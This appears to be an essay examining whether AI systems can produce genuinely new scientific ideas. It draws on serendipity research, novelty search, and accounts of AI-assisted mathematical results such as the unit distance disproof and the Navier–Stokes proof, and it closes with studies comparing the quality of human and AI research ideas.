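In the first two types, the researchers were pursuing a definite goal, so serendipity is a poor argument for having no goals. Accident is also never enough by itself. In 1912 about 500 people watched a demonstration in which an electric charge made newly discovered gases glow, but only Georges Claude saw that one of them could make a commercial light.

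Stories of accidental discovery also tend to be embellished as they are retold. Merton wrote reminders in his margins to check whether particular anecdotes were true, and mostly failed to satisfy himself that they were. Dunbar notes that some historians doubt Kekulé's account of how the image of a snake led him to the benzene ring. Yaqub required only that his cases be plausible, which is enough to classify kinds of serendipity but not to estimate how common it is.

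Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, come closer to measuring how often research goes in unexpected directions. They used machine learning to classify over 1.2 million papers arising from about 90,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. About 70% of the papers fell into at least one research category that their grant did not, or 58% after the team merged similar categories. Grants from calls aimed at a specific problem were slightly more likely than others to lead to such papers, the reverse of what defenders of unplanned research usually expect.

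However, research can spill over into another field without an accident. A cancer researcher, for example, may deliberately follow a finding into immunology. Biomedical researchers interviewed for the Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* said they changed course because of failure and curiosity as well as luck. Research plans clearly change a lot, but nobody has shown that most of the changes begin with an accident.

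### The Wright brothers' affliction

Another kind of disorder comes from people who refuse to accept what the evidence seems to show. Felin and Holweg argued in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that new knowledge depends on such people. On the usual view of rationality, people should believe a claim only as strongly as the data support it. Felin and Holweg call this data-belief symmetry, and they think AI is confined to it because AI learns from past data. But a truly new idea has no evidence yet, so somebody must first take it seriously enough to work out what would make it true, and then run the experiments that produce the evidence.

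Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and that the largest fliers, such as bustards, could barely get off the ground. He concluded that a flying machine was impossible. The astronomer Simon Newcomb agreed in 1901, and Lord Kelvin, perhaps the most eminent physicist in Britain, declined to join the Aeronautical Society because he had no faith in flying machines. Early attempts seemed to support their view. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896. In 1903 Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a large audience, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

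Wilbur Wright had described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and Orville obtained records of earlier attempts from the Smithsonian Institution and tried to work out why each machine had failed. Where LeConte had considered how much birds weighed, they studied how birds positioned their wings in a turn. They divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel and tested wings of many shapes and angles, where Lilienthal had tested only one shape. They found that some of his figures overstated lift, and they designed their aircraft from their own measurements.

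Felin and Holweg admit that they chose a case in which the unpopular belief turned out to be correct, and that such beliefs are hard to tell from delusions beforehand. This is a serious problem for their argument, because we can't know whether defying the evidence helps without also counting the failures. These include the largely forgotten inventors of perpetual motion machines, who also persisted against expert opinion.

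Lilienthal and Langley are a better comparison, because they also believed in flight. Belief may explain why all of them tried, but it cannot explain why the Wrights succeeded and the others didn't. More likely reasons are the Wrights' wind tunnel and their habit of treating each failure as information about a particular design. They gave little weight to a weak argument about birds and collected much better data of their own, so they were not disregarding evidence.

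People can also test an idea without believing it. Suppose an investor in 1900 gave powered flight a 2% chance, thought success would be worth $1 million, and could fund the decisive tests for $1,000. The expected return would be $20,000, so the investor should pay for the tests even while expecting them to fail. An AI system could make the same calculation. Developers could also have one agent work on the assumption that flight is possible and another on the assumption that it is not, without either having to be stubborn.

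Felin and Holweg go further and deny that a language model can reason or get beyond its training data. That was a common view in 2024, but agents that work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by acting and revising their guesses already do a small version of what Felin and Holweg describe. Money is a harder limit to escape. Wilbur Wright expected that pursuing his belief in human flight would take a good deal of his money and might kill him, and he could choose to take that risk. An AI agent can test only what somebody pays for, and a funder who consulted the leading physicists of 1900 would probably have turned the Wrights down.

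### Stepping stones and novelty search

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think that pursuing an ambitious goal directly is often a bad way to reach it. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) explains that Stanley calls such goals deceptive because some of the stepping stones that lead to them look nothing like them. YouTube, for example, started as a video dating site. People who keep only what seems to bring them closer to the goal will discard steps they need, so Stanley recommends giving up the goal and looking for whatever is new.

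Lehman and Stanley turned this into an algorithm called novelty search. A standard test puts simulated robots in a maze where the exit is just behind a wall but the only route to it is a long way round. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores each robot by how close it finishes to the exit. Robots that run into the dead end beside the wall score well, their descendants do the same, and the search gets stuck there.

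Novelty search ignores the exit. It runs each robot's control program and records a description of the behaviour, here the place where the robot finishes. It then compares that place with where the other robots finished, including a stored archive of earlier ones, and calculates a novelty score:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Here d₁ to dₖ are the distances to the k most similar behaviours. If k is 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2. A robot that finishes in an unexplored corridor, 8, 9 and 10 units from its nearest neighbours, scores 9, even if it is further from the exit. The algorithm copies the most novel programs with small random changes, adds some of their behaviours to the archive, and repeats. Once many robots have visited the dead end, finishing there scores almost nothing, so the search spreads into the rest of the maze. In Lehman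 and Stanley's experiments with a hard maze of this kind, novelty search nearly always found the exit, while a search directed at the exit seldom did.

This is good evidence that a machine can explore without a fixed goal, and that doing so sometimes works better than pursuing one. But it mattered that the designers described behaviour by where the robot finished. If they had used its exact wheel movements, a robot could have kept earning high scores for ever by twitching in new ways on the spot. A maze also has a limited number of places to go, whereas chemistry has far more possible molecules than anyone could make, and nearly all of them are new but useless.

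A team led by Tim Rocktäschel at Google DeepMind, whose work Budd and Scarfe describe, tried to separate interesting novelty from noise. The team calls a system open-ended if the things it produces become harder to predict for an observer whose understanding stays fixed, but easier to predict for an observer who has studied more of them. A machine that prints random digits doesn't qualify, because studying the earlier digits doesn't help predict the next one. Budd and Scarfe likewise argue that creativity is not random, and that people make accidental discoveries in directions their understanding has already set.

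The Wright brothers don't fit well with the argument for giving up goals, since they had a very ambitious goal and reached it within a few years. But they started after engineers had developed the petrol engine, mostly for other purposes, and after many people had experimented with gliders. Perhaps a goal is most useful once most of the stepping stones are in place, and wandering is more useful before that, though it is hard to know whether enough of them are in place.

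### When accidents are cheap

If discovery needs accidents, machines can supply them in any quantity. The biologist Salvador Luria recommended "controlled sloppiness", meaning experiments that are slightly untidy in ways the experimenter knows about. Yaqub gives an example from work on bacteria exposed to ultraviolet light. Careful researchers always measured survival under the same lighting, but two less careful ones sometimes left their plates near a window, and so discovered that daylight changes how many bacteria survive. A robot could vary the lighting at random and keep an exact record of where each plate had been.

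The discovery that bacteria live in the stomach and cause ulcers depended on a similar lapse. Barry Marshall was trying to grow the bacteria from patients' samples, but his laboratory threw away any plate that showed nothing after 48 hours, which was long enough for the species he thought he had. Months of attempts failed until someone left the plates in the incubator over an Easter weekend, and after five days the bacteria had grown. A robot following the laboratory's rule would have kept discarding the plates, but one programmed to keep one plate in twenty for an extra week would probably have found the bacteria sooner than Marshall did.

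But there are far too many possible accidents to try them all. An instrument with ten dials, each with ten positions, has ten billion settings, and a laboratory testing a thousand a day would need more than 27,000 years to test them. Someone also has to recognise the accident that matters. In 1928 a mould got into one of Alexander Fleming's dishes and stopped the bacteria there from growing, which led to penicillin. The biologist's floor cleaner also got into dishes and stopped cells growing. Software that flags unusual results could catch both, but only someone who knows that doctors need a substance that kills bacteria and spares the patient can see why the mould was a discovery and the floor cleaner was only a contaminant.

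AI may be well suited to part of Walpolian discovery, in which the answer belongs to a different field from the question. The investigators of the mustard gas explosion had to connect a falling blood count with the treatment of cancer. A language model trained on the literature of both fields is more likely to have information about both than most specialists are. That information is necessary for making the connection, but it is not sufficient.

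Ideas are no longer scarce, so an extra accident adds little to a laboratory that already has more leads than it can follow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output.

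### Hands, noses and unwritten know-how

People have made many lucky observations that no instrument was there to record. Constantin Fahlberg discovered saccharin after noticing that his food tasted sweet, going back to the laboratory and tasting everything on his bench. A nurse saw that babies with jaundice recovered faster near a sunny window. A technician noticed flies gathering around the urine of animals without a pancreas. The urine turned out to be full of sugar, a finding that helped lead to insulin. *The Prepared Mind*, an essay on automated laboratories, raises the concern that nobody will be left to notice when something departs from the plan. An automated laboratory records what its designers thought to measure, and they would have been unlikely to think of monitoring flies.

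But cameras are cheap, and an AI system that watches a room continuously might notice flies that a busy technician would ignore. The person with the idea also doesn't have to be at the bench. Krebs relied on Henseleit's experiments, and an AI system can direct human assistants in the same way, as long as they report oddities as well as the results it asked for.

For now, lab work does hold AI back. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues get less help from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains part of the reason. A program can check a candidate answer in mathematics at almost no cost, whereas each biomedical test is slow and expensive, and settles only part of the question. But cells take just as long to grow for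 a human scientist as for a machine, so slow tests limit how fast AI can make discoveries in biology without giving people a lasting lead.

Know-how that nobody has written down is more specifically human. Experienced scientists can often tell that a culture looks unhealthy before they can say why, because they have spent years on experiments that went wrong. Very little of that experience reaches the published papers that language models learn from. *AI needs science's search history*, from the investment firm publisher Air Street Press, compares a scientific paper to a browser history with the dead ends deleted. It suggests that the deleted material is the most likely source of training data for scientific intuition. An investor in AI has a motive to think that the missing ingredient can be collected, but the claim that papers leave out the dead ends fits what Dunbar saw. The laboratories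 he observed discussed 223 surprises in a dozen meetings, and few of these would have appeared in their papers.

The gap should narrow as laboratories automate, because machines can log every failed run, including those journals would not publish. Zitnik proposes that AI keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Such a record would give later AI systems some of what students now learn from their own failed experiments. It would be least complete for skills that depend on touch or smell, and for fields where few laboratories can afford robots.

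## Can AI trained on past work produce new ideas?

Many critics think an AI system trained on records of past work, even a complete log of every failed experiment, can only recognise patterns in them and rearrange the pieces, so people will always have to supply the really new ideas. For years this was mostly an argument about how language models work, but the mathematics of 2026 makes it possible to test the critics' claim.

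### Trained to expect the usual

The argument starts with how training penalises a language model for poor predictions. The penalty for each word is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 6.9 when p is 0.001. Training lowers the average penalty, so the model learns to write the kind of thing people usually write. Original ideas are unusual, so training seems to push the model away from them.

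However, training penalizes a model for failing to predict what somebody wrote, and some of what people wrote was original. A model that gives a very low probability to the next line of an ingenious proof gets a large penalty, and one good way to avoid it is to become better at following ingenious proofs. A series of likely steps can also lead to a very unlikely conclusion, which might surprise everyone even if no single step would. For example, if an argument takes 20 steps and a model has an even chance of choosing each one correctly, it will complete the argument in about one attempt in a million, since 0.5²⁰ is roughly 0.000001.

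If a model succeeds only once in a million attempts, the success is useless unless something can identify it. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this. The model can then learn from its own successes through reinforcement learning, and these are proofs that no person wrote. AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, learned only from games against itself. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

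Go has fixed rules, and some critics mean a more ambitious kind of originality. On Lenny's Podcast (2025), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped bring about modern AI, gave the example of Isaac Newton. Newton studied the movements of the planets and derived equations that govern the movement of all bodies. Li said there was "no way of enabling AI to do that today", even with data from modern instruments that Newton never had.

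Li was describing the systems of 2025 and expected further innovation, so this was not a claim that AI could never do it. The claim is also hard to test, because every large language model has been trained on text about Newton. Li's example is mainly about new concepts. Newton's work involved harder steps than finding an equation that fits the planets, which BACON did for Kepler's third law once people had prepared the columns of figures. Newton also had to see that a falling apple and the orbiting Moon were examples of the same thing, and to develop the mathematics of continuous change to describe it.

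Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team, appeared to agree with critics in January 2026 when he told MIT Technology Review, "I don't think models are there yet". Slashdot summarized the interview in *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026). One of the site's readers pointed out that the summary left out important context: Weil had been playing down the idea of a "game-changing" discovery, and went on to argue that AI could speed up science without reimagining an entire field. The statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy was blunter in the same interview, saying that models so far seemed "to mainly combine existing results, sometimes incorrectly".

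People combine existing results too, and Boden counts an apt combination as a form of creativity. The word "recombine" can cover almost anything, since every book in English recombines words and most good mathematics recombines known ideas. To separate people from AI, the critics need a narrower claim. They might mean that AI can't find a combination that experts had missed and would value highly, or that it can't come up with a concept that wasn't already in the material it combines. An answer to a famous open problem would be strong evidence against the first claim, but it might not involve a new concept.

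### Counting pairs of points

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbours and every pair involves two points.

Erdős found that a shrunken grid does better. Take all the points whose coordinates are whole numbers. Eight of them lie at a distance of √5 from the centre, including (1, 2) and (2, 1). If the whole grid shrinks by a factor of √5, those eight end up at a distance of exactly 1. Every point away from the edges then has eight neighbours at unit distance, which makes about 4n pairs. Some longer distances are better still:

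| Squared distance before shrinking | Neighbours at that distance | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2n |
| 5 | 8 | 4n |
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 16 | 8n |
| 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 | 32 | 16n |

We can see why the number doubles each time by treating the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When a and b are whole numbers, a + bi is called a Gaussian integer. The point's squared distance from the centre is a² + b², which equals (a + bi)(a − bi). Some ordinary primes can be factored into Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at squared distance 65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i gives the point (4, 7), and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i gives (8, −1). Each further prime that factors this way adds another choice between two factors, which doubles the number.

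But each further prime also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be much larger before most points have all their neighbours inside it. The number of neighbours per point keeps growing as n grows, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do better, and offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best known arrangement barely changed for nearly 80 years, and the best proven upper limit, from 1984, allowed roughly n^(4/3) pairs, far more than that arrangement produces.

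In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had proved Erdős wrong. Erdős had stayed with the Gaussian integers and used more and more primes. The model's construction keeps the same few primes and uses larger and larger number systems. Among the Gaussian integers, 101 has a single pair of factors, (10 + i)(10 − i). If √5 is allowed as well, 101 also equals (11 + 2√5)(11 − 2√5), and it breaks down further into four factors, which form two mirror-image pairs. One prime now gives two two-way choices. Allowing √13 too produces four pairs, and so on. (In the larger systems, mathematicians need a more general idea of a factor, but the counting works in the same way.)

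Numbers like a + b√5 crowd together everywhere along a line instead of forming a regular grid. But each has a second version, in which −√5 replaces √5 and all the arithmetic still works. For example, 2 + √5 is about 4.24, and its other version, 2 − √5, is about −0.24. The numbers form a regular grid when their versions are used as coordinates in a space with more dimensions. The construction takes every grid point whose versions all lie within a fixed distance of the centre of a region, then plots only one version of each on the flat surface. It uses number systems in which a number of length 1 in one version has length 1 in all of them. A unit step on the flat surface is therefore also a small step in every other dimension, and usually stays inside the region.

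This changes how fast the number of pairs grows. If, for example, each additional dimension multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of unit neighbours by 2, then f dimensions give N = 1,000^f points, each with 2^f neighbours, or about N^0.1. The exponent stays at about 0.1 however large N becomes, whereas in Erdős's grid it shrinks towards zero.

The real gains are much smaller. In larger number systems, the points usually become sparse so quickly that the extra neighbours disappear. To prevent this, the model used a 1960s theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, who showed that there are infinite towers of number systems, each containing the last, in which the sparseness stays limited. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) worked out a simple version that gives roughly n to the power 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin,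 one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, soon raised the exponent to 1.014. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that means about 1% more pairs for each doubling of the number of points. Even this small gain matters because Erdős had conjectured that any such gain must eventually shrink to nothing.

### Was it a new idea?

OpenAI's staff chose the problem only as part of a collection of Erdős's problems they were using to test a general-purpose model. The model produced the proof in one go, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the explanation. Outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it, and nine of them published remarks that included a shorter proof of their own.

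They found that most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Researchers had used the towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres, and had counted numbers of length 1 in a fixed number system. The new step was to let the number system grow without limit. Sawin explains why an expert might never have tried this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one richer number system and let the distances grow, as Erdős did. Every such system gives almost exactly Erdős's answer, so nothing suggests that changing the system helps. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) explains that the method needs an infinite sequence of number systems that do not become sparse too fast, and that this requirement forces the systems to keep growing.

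Jacob Tsimerman had come close. He had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size and had considered letting the size increase, but found that "a very scary dynamic" which often doesn't work out. The model, by contrast, at one point described enormous size in its working notes as "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar, who read the notes, observed that the model went through a wide range of ideas quickly but worked methodically on the crucial one when it got there. So the model both generated the right idea among many others and singled it out for more effort, at least in a subject where it could test an idea by calculating.

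The mathematicians disagreed about how original this was. Shankar thought it showed that AI can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, was very surprised by the news but less so after seeing the construction, which he considered a natural but far from trivial extension of Erdős's own. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that a group with the expertise of the nine could have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. But she added that nobody would have had a reason to assemble such a group.

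Erdős had said for decades that the conjecture was true, and most people who worked on it tried to prove it. The model instead spent most of its effort trying to disprove it. Felin and Holweg admired the Wright brothers in large part for the same kind of decision, to look where respected people thought there was nothing to find. The decision may have been easier for a system with no career to protect and plenty of computing time, but people usually regard it as creative when a person makes it.

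Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, suggested a way to measure the difficulty of an idea. Imagine giving an expert the shortest possible series of hints from which they could reconstruct the proof, and writing the hints as k binary digits. An expert with no hints could try every possible series, so the total effort is about

2^k + t

where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the right hints. If k is 10, there are 1,024 series to try. If k is 40, there are about a trillion. Gowers thought an expert would need only a few hints here: look for a counterexample, generalise the standard construction, and use growing number systems with primes of limited size. He guessed that a celebrated earlier proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, on a related question about distances, would have needed many more.

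Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering if it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he thought a proof would probably have taken a major new idea. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the field's most prestigious journal, without hesitation. He also bet that AI would soon solve problems that people would find it hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

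Wood warned that a single success doesn't show how often AI had claimed proofs that were wrong, and Daniel Litt pointed out that the best results had come from running models through entire lists of problems. Both points matter when deciding how much to trust or pay for these systems, but they matter less to whether AI can have a new idea, because a correct proof is still correct even if many wrong ones came before it.

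### Navier–Stokes and the question of credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that a flow can blow up in this way.

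According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its staff heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. They told some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, so nobody had to guess which was true. Nearly 100 agents then settled a related question about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over to it, and gave them the new result. They also used Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups. About 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the first ones started. People steered this work much more than the disproof in May.

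Much of the approach came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The official problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Most experts left the force out because they expected it to make no difference, Scientific American explains, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that they might be able to use it to make the equations break down. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes their method as adding small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow, one after another. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction until it takes over, just in time for the next one. Infinitely many corrections occur in a finite time, and the fluid's speed becomes infinite.

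In their method, each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force became too rough for the prize problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that AI supplied the missing step. OpenAI's agents found a solution in which a vortex spirals inwards while stretching out like spaghetti. The enormous terms in the equations almost cancel, so the remaining force is smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

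The dispute over credit also involves Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They had spent about a year using language models to extend the same method, and they announced results on frictionless fluids 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Quanta Magazine interpreted a statement by Buckmaster as suggesting that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to work the pair did with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that any of its researchers or agents saw the work before it was public, but accepts that the pair were first to the result on frictionless fluids with an outside force. It says anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out.

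Even if OpenAI's account is fully accurate, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method. The Navier–Stokes result is therefore good evidence that AI can complete a very difficult research programme that people have begun. The unit distance result is stronger evidence that AI can find a new direction.

GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant to prove. A proof can also pass the computer's check without teaching anybody much. Buckmaster called the first AI proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". Days before the announcement, Tao had used Navier–Stokes to illustrate this danger. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026),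 he argued that a company might settle the problem in private with enormous computing power and add almost nothing to mathematics.

By November there was a proof that was easier to learn from. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) reported that Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had, with heavy AI assistance, written a human-readable proof that frictionless fluids can blow up with no outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster also proved this for the Navier–Stokes equations.

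### Proofs as well as counterexamples

Gowers's relief in May depended on the difference between finding a counterexample and finding a proof. A single counterexample disproves a conjecture, but proving one often requires ruling out infinitely many possibilities. In November, AI produced proofs of that kind.

In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It states that a certain function equals zero only at some well-understood points and at points on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The title of Tao's post refers to the generalised version, which covers a family of similar functions. Tao ranked this proof last among that month's results for how well mathematicians had digested it, so it is too early to judge how original the method was.

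VP ≠ VNP is a problem from the late 1970s about the limits of calculation. In a square of four numbers, with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a square with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. A shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found one for the permanent, and AI-written proofs now show that no shortcut of that kind exists. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released the proofs on 23 November, both with versions in Lean. Lance Fortnow (2026), an expert on such questions, called the result in *VP ≠ VNP* the year's most important in computational complexity "for now". He was judging its importance rather than its originality, but it is hard to see how luck alone could rule out every such shortcut.

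Two further counterexamples followed in December. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules for stretching and turning a space. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, leaves its axis in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on the standard infinite-dimensional space also leaves some smaller part in place. By the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators on other infinite-dimensional spaces that leave no such part in place. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs one on the standard space. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed proof checkers.

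Two days later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the model constructed "exotic" spheres. These match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere if bending and creasing are allowed, but cannot match it smoothly. The model proved the main result in Lean. Mathematicians have had only days to consider which ideas in these two results are new.

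A race to find high-ranking elliptic curves in the same months was much more conventional. These curves have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank measures how rich it is in solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The new record doesn't settle the open question of whether ranks have an upper limit.

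### What kind of creativity is this?

In Boden's terms, the elliptic curve records are exploration, since people had already established the method. The Navier–Stokes proof is mostly exploration too, though of a method so new and difficult that few people had mastered it. The unit distance construction is a combination, and a very apt one, because hardly any geometers expected towers of number systems to be relevant.

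The construction was arguably also transformational. People who generalised Erdős's grid had chosen one number system and kept it fixed. The model dropped that restriction, much as Kekulé dropped the assumption that carbon atoms form open strings. But number theorists had already dropped it in their own subject, and the construction did not create a new field of research. Bloom thought it showed that number theory has much more to contribute to such problems than people had suspected, but that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

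These results refute the claim that AI trained on past work cannot originate anything. The towers and the problem were both available to everyone, but a model connected them in a way that experts had missed for decades, and experts judged the result worthy of the best journals. Anyone who calls this mere recombination would have to say the same of much admired human work.

They do not show that AI can create a concept that changes how other people think. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) divides discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. It gives examples of AI producing new solutions, such as predictions of how proteins fold, and new equations, such as a formula for the concentration of dark matter. It puts a question mark under new frameworks. The paper predates the autumn's results,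 but as far as anyone can yet tell, those results don't show that AI can create a new framework.

That gap may reflect what people have asked for as much as what AI can do. Shalyt and colleagues point out that early programs such as BACON looked for explicit laws, while the most celebrated recent systems, including AlphaFold, make accurate predictions without explaining them. They attribute the change to human incentives and practical choices. They also admit that their categories overlap. Karl Schwarzschild's solution to Einstein's equations was only a solution, but it led physicists to black holes. People took decades to appreciate that, and it could take as long to find out whether one of the constructions of 2026 has similar consequences.

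### Could AI have discovered relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a harder test. As the host of Lenny's Podcast retold it, an AI system would get everything people knew before Einstein's breakthroughs and would have to make those breakthroughs itself. (The host put the cut-off at the end of the twentieth century, presumably meaning the nineteenth.) Li, the guest, agreed that AI was nowhere near passing and said it would also fail an easier test based on Newton.

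Special relativity is a good choice because so much of it was already on paper. In 1904 Hendrik Lorentz published equations relating the measurements of someone at rest to those of someone moving at speed v. The one for time is

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

where x is position, c is the speed of light, and γ is 1.25 at 60% of that speed. Lorentz regarded t′ as a mathematical convenience. In 1905 Einstein derived the same equations from two principles. The laws of physics are the same for everyone moving steadily, and everyone measures the same speed for light. He concluded that t′ is simply the time for the moving person, so two people can disagree about whether two events happened at once and both be right. His great step was to give up the idea of a single time for the whole universe.

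A model trained on everything up to 1904 would get no credit for producing the right equation, because Lorentz already had it. Someone would have to judge whether the model understood what the equation meant. Today's models learn from far more text than survives from before 1905, so failing the test might show only that the model had too little training data. Passing could be the result of a single later preface or footnote that slipped into the training data. The examiners also know the answer, and if they ask about light and moving bodies, they have already given some of what Gowers would count as hints.

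The unit distance problem has provided something like a small version of this test. After OpenAI's announcement, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a multi-agent system running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given the same problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds of exploration, the agents passed on partial results, objections and failed attempts, and they produced a 22-page draft with the same central design as OpenAI's solution. This suggests that the idea was within reach of more than one AI system and that the disproof in May was not a fluke. But the developers chose the problem knowing that a counterexample existed, which nobody had known in May.

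People posed all of the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, most of them decades earlier. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, argues that a scientist's part in such work can shrink to little more than setting the objective, writing the prompt and supervising. OpenAI describes choosing the problems that matter as a job for people. Its staff did work that way, but this isn't evidence that AI would choose badly, because nobody asked the agents to choose. Gowers expects AI to soon become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

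Mathematics also has an advantage over the physics of Einstein's time, because a checker could reject nearly everything that 10,000 agents wrote about fluids and keep the one argument that worked. Physicists in 1905 had no such way to confirm that Einstein was right, and many of them remained unconvinced for years. If a machine had given them a hundred new theories of space and time, including relativity, they would still have had to work out which one to take seriously.

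## Whose research ideas are better, and whose are more varied?

Very few research ideas resemble relativity. Most are modest, such as a way to make a program slightly more accurate or a guess about why one group of patients recovers faster, and science needs a huge number of them. The proofs of 2026 don't show whether AI is good at producing such ideas, because they were exceptional successes on problems that people had already chosen. Several teams have tested this more directly by comparing the quality and variety of ideas from people and AI systems on the same topics. Variety matters because a thousand good ideas help a field much less if they are all essentially the same.

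### Ideas that looked better than they were

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large blind comparison. They paid 49 researchers who study how computers process language to write one idea each within ten days. All the ideas were about better ways to word instructions to language models, for example to reduce bias or get sums right. A system built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Another program then rewrote every proposal in a single style, and in a small trial experts did no better than chance at picking out the AI's. The 79 experts who reviewed the ideas rated the AI's as significantly more novel than the researchers', and perhaps slightly less feasible.

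The reviewers had only proposals to go on, so they had to guess whether the methods would work. In a follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers find out. Each received one idea at random, without learning who had written it, and spent about 103 hours on average carrying it out and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. New reviewers then scored the finished projects, again blind. These are the average scores out of 10, before and after the work:

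| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
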